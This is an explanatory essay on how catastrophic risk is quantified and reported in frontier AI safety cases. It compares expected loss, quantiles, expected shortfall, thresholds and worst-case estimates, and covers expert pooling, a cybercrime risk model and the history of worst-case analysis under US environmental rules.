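# Worst case, distribution or expectation: reporting catastrophic risk in a safety case

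## Safety cases and the ways to summarise a risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release the system. An independent reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator decides. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and offshore oil, railways and military aviation use them too. The older approach was to show that a plant followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that a rulebook gives a developer little reason to examine the system as a whole.

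In 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March) and a paper by Buhl and colleagues (October) extended the idea of a safety case to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Developers have since adopted the idea, at least as an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

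A safety case has four parts. The claim, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective, is what the developer undertakes to show. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and the evidence supports those smaller claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. Its scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build software around it, and once progress uses up that allowance the developer must write a new case. The claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, and a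 report from outside testers who attack the model. Buhl and colleagues do not say that such a case would be good enough.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, think AI safety cases have lost much of that field's method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. In much of the AI work, they argue, developers instead make the case at release, on the grounds that they have looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover the system from design to decommissioning and to rest on a proper risk assessment. Their criticism about the life cycle is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do ask developers to update the case as the system changes. Their criticism about risk assessment seems stronger, and it raises the problem of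 how to measure risk.

### Why a claim about catastrophe needs a measure

A reviewer can check whether a system is "acceptably safe" only after someone specifies how much risk is acceptable and what quantity to measure it by. A safety case cannot rest on a claim of zero risk. A nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues point out, and the people affected have to decide how much of that risk to tolerate.

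Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is, which leaves open how to combine them. An analyst could multiply the two, list them side by side, or pick one severity and report only its probability. The choice hardly matters if a hazard has one typical outcome, such as a chemical burn to a worker. But catastrophic harm from AI has no typical outcome. Clymer and colleagues suggest a range from 10–100 lives lost to "total human disempowerment", and over a range that wide, the choice of method can change the result.

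Both of the 2024 papers set a level of severity and limit the probability of harm that severe. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by a level of harm such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and require the probability of one during the deployment window (the period the safety case covers) to stay below a threshold such as 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues use 1,000 deaths in their example. Neither paper presents its figure as the right one. Clymer and colleagues also want lower probability thresholds for worse harms, which requires more than one level of severity, and they point to the matrix used in civil aviation, which has five levels of likelihood and five of severity.

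The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the same inquiry, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, adds that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Two developers could therefore each pass their own test while measuring different things.

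### The measures

The loss, L, is the harm from a system over a stated period, counted in one unit. Here, L is the number of deaths in a year. Nobody knows next year's loss, so an analyst describes it with a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible loss.

Distribution: F(x) = P(L ≤ x), the probability that the loss comes to x or less.

The exceedance curve presents the same information by plotting the probability that the loss exceeds each possible size. It starts high on the left, where losses are small, and falls towards zero on the right.

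Exceedance curve: P(L > x) = 1 − F(x), for every x.

The right-hand end of that curve is the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the rare, very large losses. There is no general rule for where the tail begins, so anyone who talks about "tail risk" should say which losses they mean.

Tail: all outcomes with L > u, for some high u that the analyst states.

A board will find two curves harder to compare than two numbers, so analysts summarise each curve as a number. The most direct way is to choose a size of loss that matters and report the probability of exceeding it, which is a single point on the curve. The limits in the 2024 papers are of this kind, ignoring the difference between "more than" and "at least".

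The worst-case estimate is the loss in the most harmful scenario the analyst is willing to consider. It usually comes without a probability.

Worst-case estimate: the largest L(s) among all scenarios s in a set S.

A great deal hangs on S. Add a nastier scenario and the estimate goes up, however far-fetched the addition.

The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability.

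Expected loss: E[L] = the sum of x × P(L = x) over all possible losses x.

The expected loss also equals the area under the exceedance curve, so a very thin tail can contribute as much as a steady run of small accidents if it stretches far enough to the right. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. Any positive probability times infinity is infinite, so the expected loss is the same whether a system has a one in a million chance of ending humanity or a one in ten chance. They address this with a principle from British safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the party responsible for a risk keeps reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Another option is to count only deaths among people now alive, which keeps the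 expected loss finite, although some would say it leaves out most of what is at stake.

A quantile is the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability. Finance calls it value at risk.

Quantile: q(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least α.

With α at 99%, the quantile is the loss that the system does not exceed in at least 99 years out of 100, if the years are alike. It does not show how bad the remaining year might be. The expected shortfall takes this into account by averaging the loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. It is never smaller than the quantile at the same level.

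Expected shortfall: ES(α) = the average of q(u) over all u from α to 1.

For the worst 1%, α is again 99%. The calculation starts with the most harmful outcome and moves down through milder ones until their probabilities add up to 1%, counting only part of the last outcome's probability if necessary. It then takes the average loss over that 1%. The finance literature also uses conditional value at risk and several other names for this measure, but their definitions do not always match exactly.

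### Two systems compared

In an invented example, system A causes 10 deaths in a year with probability 0.1, 1,000 deaths with probability 0.001, and otherwise none. System B causes 10 deaths in a year with probability 0.01, 100,000 deaths with probability 0.000019, and otherwise none. A has small accidents ten times as often as B, but B has a very small chance of an accident that kills a hundred times as many people as A's worst.

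The expected loss for A is 10 × 0.1 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 2 deaths a year. For B it is also 2, from 10 × 0.01 + 100,000 × 0.000019. Half of A's expected loss comes from its small accidents, while 95% of B's comes from an accident expected about once in 53,000 years.

A's 99% quantile is 10 deaths, because A causes no deaths with probability 89.9% and 10 or fewer with probability 99.9%. B's is also 10, because B causes no deaths with probability 98.9981%, just below 99%.

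The expected shortfall takes one more step. A's worst 1% consists of the 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths and another 0.9% taken from the outcomes with 10 deaths:

(0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 10) ÷ 0.01 = 109 deaths.

B's worst 1% consists of the 0.0019% chance of 100,000 deaths, with outcomes of 10 deaths making up the rest:

(0.000019 × 100,000 + 0.009981 × 10) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 200 deaths.

| Measure | System A | System B | Safer system |
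|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 deaths | 2 deaths | Tie |
| 99% quantile | 10 deaths | 10 deaths | Tie |
| Worst case | 1,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths | A |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 109 deaths | about 200 deaths | A |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 53,000 | B |

The 50-death line resembles a threshold in a draft US bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

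A and B tie on two measures, A ranks as safer on two others, and B ranks as safer on one. All the figures in the table are correct, and the probabilities are undisputed. B's developer can truthfully report a chance of mass death about fifty times lower than A's, while A's developer can truthfully report a worst case one hundredth the size of B's and an expected shortfall about half as large. The choice of measure may therefore determine which is judged safer.

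Most of these measures also have a setting that can change how A and B compare, so naming the measure is not enough. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 10,000 reduces A's chance of crossing it to zero while B's stays at 1 in 53,000, which reverses the comparison in the last row of the table. Raising the quantile from 99% to 99.95% gives 1,000 deaths for A and 10 for B, while raising it to 99.999% gives 1,000 for A and 100,000 for B. B's quantile is also sensitive to small changes in probability. If the chance of its small accident were 0.99% instead of 1%, its 99% quantile would fall from 10 deaths to none, even though the chance of 100,000 deaths would be unchanged.

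The example limits from 2024 also lead to different conclusions. Suppose that 1,000 deaths counts as a catastrophe and that the deployment window is one year. A fails the 0.1% threshold of Clymer and colleagues because its risk is exactly 0.1% and must be lower, while B passes comfortably. Both systems fail the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, A by a factor of 10,000 and B by a factor of 190. Under both limits, B's 100,000 deaths count as no worse than A's 1,000, because each limit applies to a single point on the exceedance curve.

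The measures disagree because the two curves cross. Below 1,000 deaths A's curve is higher, because A is more likely to exceed any loss of that size. From 1,000 deaths upwards A's curve is at zero and B's is not. If one system's curve lay at or below the other's at every size of loss, none of the five measures could rank that system as more dangerous, whatever the setting. When the curves cross, somebody has to decide how much a rare enormous loss should weigh against more frequent smaller ones. A reader with both curves can see that decision and make it differently, which is impossible with one number from each developer because those numbers don't show whether the curves cross.

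## Defining the harm and estimating its scenarios

The probabilities for systems A and B were given, but for a real system someone has to estimate them, after first deciding what the curve describes. Five choices matter most: the unit of harm, the period, how many models the claim covers, whether losses are counted per incident or per year, and whether the figure is the total risk or only the risk the system adds.

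### Choices that come before the number

Ranking incidents by deaths can give the opposite order from ranking them by dollars. Suppose a wave of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) costs $2 billion and kills nobody, while an attack on a water plant costs $50 million and kills 30 people. Comparing their total harm in dollars requires a price for each death, and the water plant attack is worse only if that price exceeds $65 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) measures all harm in dollars, although it notes that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill.

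*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has a table of six severity bands that lists several units of harm side by side. In four of the bands, the lower limits work out to $10 million per death. The fourth band starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, which is $1 million per death, and the rate in the top band is $0.8 million. An incident that costs $50 billion therefore falls in the fourth band, but it would fall in the third if the rate were $10 million per death throughout.

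The period matters just as much. System A's yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is about 1 in 100 over ten years and 1 in 2,000 over six months. A failed the threshold of Clymer and colleagues over a year, but a developer who planned to withdraw it after six months would pass without changing the system.

Aviation measures exposure in flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. It converts this to once in 114,155 aircraft years, which assumes that the aircraft flies continuously. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit would be once in about 333,000 years. For an AI model, the equivalent of a flight hour might be a conversation or an hour of autonomous work. A fixed limit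 per conversation permits more harm each year as use grows.

A developer may also run many models at once. If it has twenty, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 500. If all twenty share a single flaw, the chance could stay at 1 in 10,000, but all twenty would fail together. The expected loss is the same either way, and twenty separate safety cases would show neither figure. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record which models an assessment covers, from a single build to a product series that includes future versions.

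The next choice is whether to define harm per incident or by the yearly total. Model-assisted fraud might consist of 200 incidents a year at $10 million each, which total $2 billion, but none would reach a limit of $1 billion per incident. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers events with 1,000 or more deaths, so a model that contributed to 5,000 separate single deaths in a year would satisfy it.

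Uplift is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If cybercrime costs $10 billion a year without AI and $12 billion with it, the uplift is $2 billion, or 20%. But "without it" can mean more than one thing. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, withdrawing this one might change almost nothing. Every developer in a crowded market could then truthfully claim an uplift close to zero, even though their models together add $2 billion a year. The two papers by Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline in which attackers get negligible help from any AI.

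A ratio to the baseline is not a useful measure of uplift when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, which they assume does not happen today. If any such attacks happened with AI, the ratio would be infinite regardless of their number. Loss of control over an AI system also has a baseline of zero, because the risk cannot exist without AI, so its uplift is the total risk.

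### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Once these choices are settled, the usual starting point is the definition of risk in Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). The paper defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and the consequences it would have.

Risk: the set of all triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the loss it causes.

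To turn the list into an exceedance curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most severe and adds up their probabilities from the bottom. Here is an invented list for one system over one year:

| Scenario | Deaths | Probability | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical advice | 5 | 2% | 2.451% |
| Attack on a hospital network | 40 | 0.4% | 0.451% |
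| Attack on a water supply | 600 | 0.05% | 0.051% |
| Release of a pathogen | 200,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The last column gives the height of the curve, which descends in steps. Only the water attack and the pathogen would kill more than 100 people, so the chance of exceeding 100 deaths is 0.05% + 0.001% = 0.051%, or about 1 in 2,000. Adding the probabilities is exact only if no more than one scenario can happen in the year. If several can happen, or one can repeat, their losses also add up, so the analyst has to simulate many years and count how often the total exceeds each size.

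How finely the analyst divides the list does not affect the curve. Splitting the water attack into ten scenarios, one per city, each with a probability of 0.005%, leaves every step where it was. Omitting a scenario, however, lowers the curve at every loss smaller than that scenario's. An analyst can add a final entry for "everything else", but then has to guess its probability and severity.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

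Murray and colleagues developed a six-step method at SaferAI, a research organisation, to try to fill in such a list for AI misuse. They published it in December 2025, and the cybersecurity paper applies it.

The analyst begins with the scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a form of attack. In cybercrime, the categories yield 560 combinations. The researchers cut these to nine by removing unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favouring attacks that have been common in the past and that AI seems likely to help. They acknowledge a bias towards familiar crimes, but argue that novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This argument is reasonable for an estimate of ordinary yearly damage. It is much weaker for catastrophe, because an attack that nobody has yet tried could account for most of the tail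 risk.

In the second step the analyst breaks each scenario into factors:

Expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected loss. With 200 attackers, 10 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, the expected loss is $100 million a year. With 250 attackers, 12 attempts each, an 8% chance and $1.25 million, it is $300 million, although no factor has grown by more than 60%. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage of the attack, because an attacker has to pass them all. Murray and colleagues take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which has 14 tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through the victim's network. If an attack has five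 stages and AI raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the overall chance rises from about 3% to about 8%. Engineers normally add a "leak" term for routes to success outside the model, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

They then set the baseline using historical rates, incident reports and the judgement of a specialist who reviews each model. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was due to check, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and used planted errors. Data on cybercrime are also poor in ways a reviewer can't fix, since attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

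The fourth step is to choose risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the factors. The cybersecurity paper uses two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people), even though one of the nine scenarios is phishing, so estimators have to extrapolate from performance on code.

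Experts then estimate the uplift. For each factor, they judge how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed at that stage if a certain task is the hardest the model can solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. After a group discussion, they estimate again. A single scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 such estimates per expert and up to a month of part-time work.

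The last step is Monte Carlo propagation, which runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers. On each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values through the model. The results of all the runs form a distribution.

Each run yields an expected yearly loss, and the random draws represent doubt about the factors, so the output is a distribution of expected losses rather than the distribution of losses in the earlier table. If everyone agrees that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion in damage and otherwise causes none, the output would be a single spike at $1 billion, although the loss in any year would be either zero or $1 trillion. The method can support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that the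 expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". The abstract of the methodology paper goes further and offers claims about the probability that yearly damages exceed a given amount. Those claims would require a second layer of simulation for chance itself, which Murray and colleagues mention but leave out.

They also warn that the method probably underestimates risk when damage has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately. The choice of distribution is part of the problem. For quantities such as damage per attack, the computer fits a distribution with a hard minimum a, a most likely value m and a hard maximum b:

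Mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6.

The expected loss is $9.8 million if the minimum is $1 million, the most likely value is $2 million and the maximum is $50 million. Raising the maximum to $500 million raises the expected loss to $84.8 million. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on the maximum, which is probably the hardest of the three values for an expert to estimate.

### Nine models of cybercrime

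The nine risk models range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the uplift for one risk model, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity specialists. They also used it to estimate the uplift for the ransomware model, so that they could compare its estimates with the experts'.

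With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models, most of all in phishing. They would rise further if AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Expected losses fell in the models of state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that AI tools at that level would hinder skilled attackers. But the language model also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't change. At least part of the fall may therefore come from how the language model's estimates represent uncertainty.

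The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than theirs, by as much as 70%. Multiplying the estimates makes these gaps much larger. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 55% lower, their product would be about one eleventh of the humans'. In places, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

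The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and about more capable AI. In their combined distribution, more than three-quarters of the results fall below the mean, and a few very high estimates account for much of the expected loss. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for that factor, and another gave the same figure at every level of difficulty. The language model's five personas agreed more closely, which may reflect accuracy or just the fact that one model produced all five. They also sometimes gave lower uplift estimates for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt said that this AI could solve all the easier ones as well.

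For a safety case, the scope of these estimates may be a bigger problem than the width of their ranges. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so a developer whose argument depends on safeguards would need to add a factor for the chance that attackers get past them. They leave out improvements in defence and the likelihood that easier attacks attract more attackers. The nine scenarios also don't cover all of the risk, so a developer cannot compare their sum with a limit on total risk without first estimating what share of the total they represent.

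### Pooling the experts

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million. When experts disagree by this much, the rule for combining their estimates can determine the result.

Arithmetic mean: (0.001 + 0.0000001) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,000.

Geometric mean: √(0.001 × 0.0000001) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The second figure is one-fiftieth of the first. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the system would fail under one rule and pass under the other, even though both rules use the same evidence from the same two people.

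One argument for the arithmetic mean is that if two experts are equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is half of one estimate plus half of the other. The arithmetic mean also keeps an exceedance curve consistent. If an analyst pools the probability of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and the probability of more than 10,000, the two results add up to the pooled probability of more than 1,000. With geometric means they generally don't. The drawback is that when the estimates are far apart, the higher one almost entirely determines the result. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and the other says 1 in a trillion, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000.

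The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are measuring the same thing with error, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Averaging the orders of magnitude lets those errors cancel and limits the influence of a single very high estimate. If eight experts say 1 in 10 million and a ninth says 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is about 1 in 3.6 million and the arithmetic mean about 1 in 9,000. Statisticians often apply the rule to odds, which for rare events are almost the same as probabilities. The group then reaches the same answer whether its members update on new evidence before or after pooling, provided they agree on what the evidence implies.

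However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to overconfident low estimates. If the optimist in the pair lowers their estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 billion, the pooled figure drops from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. If any expert gives an estimate of zero, the pooled figure is zero, regardless of the other estimates.

How to combine the experts' estimates depends largely on why they disagree. Two experts who accept the same route to catastrophe but differ about the numbers are plausibly making noisy measurements of one quantity. If only one of them thinks the route exists, the geometric mean of their estimates is a figure that neither has any reason to believe. A gap of four orders of magnitude is more likely to reflect this second kind of disagreement, so the arithmetic mean seems the better default for a safety case, as long as the individual estimates appear beside it.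 The Monte Carlo runs of Murray and colleagues amount to an arithmetic mean, because they draw each expert equally often. Wisakanto and colleagues use a more cautious rule than either mean. Their assessors compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate that survives, which could be 1 in 1,000 for the pair above.

### Bands instead of numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published their framework in April 2025. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of accident sequences that lead to core damage. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could harm. For each of these, they write scenarios as chains of cause and effect, then give each scenario a severity band and a likelihood band instead of a number.

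The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A matrix converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the headline result is the highest level any scenario receives.

The argument for bands is that exact probabilities for events without precedent suggest a precision that nobody has. The worry is fair, since human and language-model estimates of the same ransomware risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Bands are also quicker to assign, so assessors can assess more scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors must also write down their evidence and assumptions for each scenario, so that a reviewer can check them.

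Bands discard a lot of information, though. Risk level 4 includes a 1 in 100 chance of a single death, which is an expected loss of 0.01 deaths. It also includes a chance just under 1 in 10,000 of 3 million deaths, an expected loss of about 300, which is 30,000 times larger. The bands also don't fit every limit. The third severity band starts at 700 deaths, so a scenario in it may or may not reach the 1,000 deaths in Buhl and colleagues' example limit.

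Reporting the highest level also means that the risks of separate scenarios are not added together. Ten separate scenarios that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 1,000 people all receive level 4, and so does the system. An assessor who described them as one scenario with a probability of about 1 in 200 would give it level 5. Both descriptions produce the same exceedance curve. A reader could still rebuild a rough curve from the framework's output, which includes a count of scenarios in each pair of bands. If the scenarios do not overlap, adding the lower limits of their probabilities gives a floor for the curve, and adding the upper limits gives a ceiling, usually ten times higher. These bounds can be calculated only at the six severities where a band begins.

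The likelihood table has a gap at the rare end. One band covers probabilities from 1 in 10 million down to 1 in 100 million, and the next begins at 1 in a trillion. A scenario with a 1 in a billion chance of killing 500 million people falls between them. Rounding its probability up gives risk level 6, and rounding it down gives level 0.

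## Reporting a worst case

An analyst who distrusts a figure like 1 in a billion can leave out the probability and report only how bad the harm could be. A worst-case estimate requires no data on how often events happen, and a board can understand it immediately. But people use "worst case" for at least four different calculations, which can give very different answers for the same system.

### Four kinds of worst case

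In an invented example, a chemical plant stores chlorine in five separate tanks, and 20,000 people live or work within reach of the gas.

The physical maximum is the most harm that the size of the hazard and the laws of nature allow. For the plant it is 20,000 deaths, however many valves fail and whichever way the wind blows, because only 20,000 people are close enough to die. The physical maximum is often too large to be useful, though. For an engineered pathogen it is the whole human population, so every AI system that might help someone make one would get the same figure.

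The maximum credible event is the largest event that experts think possible, given what they know about the mechanism. Earthquake engineers estimate it from the length of a fault and how far it has slipped in the past. At the plant, engineers might conclude that no accident could burst more than one tank, which would limit the toll to 6,000. They could be wrong, as the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was when it calculated in 2002 that the highest tsunami there would be 5.7 metres. The one that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres.

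A reasonable worst case is a severe scenario that leaves out variations the analyst considers too unlikely to plan for. At the plant, it might be a leak that takes staff half an hour to stop and kills 300 people. Choosing this scenario requires a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes down the cut-off.

Analysts can also build a worst case by breaking the loss into factors, setting each to a pessimistic value and combining them, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission did in its 1957 study of reactor accidents. For the plant, a large leak, a slow response, still air and crowded streets might together give 4,000 deaths. Analysts get that total from the inputs instead of choosing it directly, and no one knows how unlikely it is.

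The plant's worst case is therefore 20,000, 6,000, 4,000 or 300 deaths, depending on the calculation, and only 20,000 is a true upper limit on the number of deaths. A safety case that reports a worst case has to state which calculation produced it.

### Where the analyst stops

Unless it is a physical maximum, a worst case depends on which scenarios the analyst thinks of. System A's worst case was 1,000 deaths. If a colleague adds a scenario that kills a million people with a probability of 1 in 10 billion a year, the worst case becomes a thousand times larger, while the expected loss rises only from 2 deaths to 2.0001. The two worst cases differ even though neither analyst has made an error. Reporting a worst case also penalises developers who spend longer looking for ways their system could cause harm, because further searching can raise the figure but never lower it.

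American regulators faced this problem in the 1980s. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, issued a rule for agencies that wanted to proceed without important information. If the information was unobtainable or exorbitantly expensive, the agency had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable that case was. The Council later found nothing in the official record to explain why it had chosen a worst case. The purpose was apparently to stop agencies from treating unknown harms as zero.

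In August 1985 the Council proposed to drop the requirement. Many respondents had complained that an analyst can always make a worst case worse by adding another variable (Federal Register, 1985). Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, had told the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". The Council also cited a 1984 decision in which a federal appeals court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to prepare a worst-case analysis that assumed its forest herbicides caused cancer. The bureau had objected that this would be pure guesswork, because no credible data suggested that they caused cancer at any dose.

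In draft guidance of 1983, the Council had already tried to keep the worst case but apply the rule only to harms above some initial level of probability. It withdrew the draft after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. The final rule, in the Federal Register (1986), relies on evidence instead. An agency that cannot get the information must disclose the gap, explain why it matters, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the impacts by generally accepted scientific methods. It must include catastrophic impacts of low probability, provided that the analysis rests on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

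Some respondents suspected that agencies disliked worst-case analysis because it exposed the harm their own programmes might do. The Council conceded that agencies could prepare such an analysis, but still considered the technique flawed. Its reform removed the duty to analyse the worst case and to indicate how likely it was. The Council declined to require a formal risk assessment instead, or to require agencies to state how probable each impact was, though it encouraged them to give probabilities when the data were "relatively reliable".

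The decision still depended on probability. *Educated Guesses* (1990), a law review note, points out that an agency cannot judge whether an impact is "reasonably foreseeable" without some view of its probability. Another note, *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* (1988), supports the new test, which it describes as a qualitative probability threshold. With a qualitative threshold, though, two agencies can apply different cut-offs without either stating its own.

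The evidence test still seems an improvement, since a reviewer can check whether evidence exists but not whether someone has imagined hard enough. It works best for hazards that scientists have studied. If an AI system could do something that no earlier system could, there may be little evidence because the danger is new, and a developer could dismiss the scenario as conjecture.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept ordering worst-case analyses after 1986 (Masterman, 1989, *Worst Case Analysis*). The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Act did not require them. The substance of the 1986 approach remained in force until 2025, when the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act.

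### One rule, different degrees of caution

Even if analysts agree on where to stop, their worst cases may not be comparable, because some are much less likely than others. Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) gives an example from hazardous waste regulation. Assessors assumed that the person most exposed to a site lived right at its boundary, in the path of the pollution. This was nearly true at some sites, but at others the nearest house was hundreds of yards away or in a different direction. Finkel writes in a shorter article that one site might therefore have an estimated cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100,000, even though the higher estimate was less credible.

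Finkel defends cautious estimates in general, but he regards this as one of two strong arguments against them. The other is that a fixed pessimistic rule discourages research. If a regulator announces that it will use whichever animal test gives the highest estimate, a company has almost no incentive to pay for another test.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) shows that comparing upper bounds can also lead a regulator to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose chemical X gives 1 in 10,000 people cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical Y is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance its risk is 1 in 1,000. A regulator who looks only at upper bounds will ban Y. Yet the chance of cancer from Y is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from X.

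The distortion grows when assessors multiply pessimistic inputs. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each to twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which two alternative values for each of three factors produced estimates that varied by a factor of 35,000. An assessor who always picks the more pessimistic value would report the highest of those estimates.

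How cautious the final figure is depends on the number of factors. Suppose the factors are independent and each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for the natural logarithm. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so each factor's 95th percentile is e^1.645, or about 5.2, times its median.

Pessimistic figure for n factors: e^(1.645 × n) times the median of the product.

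The spread of the product grows more slowly, because the factors are rarely all high at once. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the standard deviation of a sum of n independent terms is √n times that of one term.

True 95th percentile of the product: e^(1.645 × √n) times the median.

| Factors | Pessimistic figure | True 95th percentile | Where the pessimistic figure lies | Chance that it is too low |
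|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 × median | 5.2 × median | 95th percentile | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 139 × median | 17 × median | 99.8th percentile | about 1 in 460 |
| 6 | 19,300 × median | 56 × median | 99.997th percentile | about 1 in 36,000 |

The analyst follows the same rule in every row, but the six-factor estimate is about 80 times less likely to be too low than the three-factor one.

This can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system C has three factors and a median of 100 deaths, while system D has six factors and a median of 1. The rule gives a worst case of 13,900 deaths for C and 19,300 for D, so D looks more dangerous. But the true 95th percentile is about 1,700 deaths for C and 56 for D.

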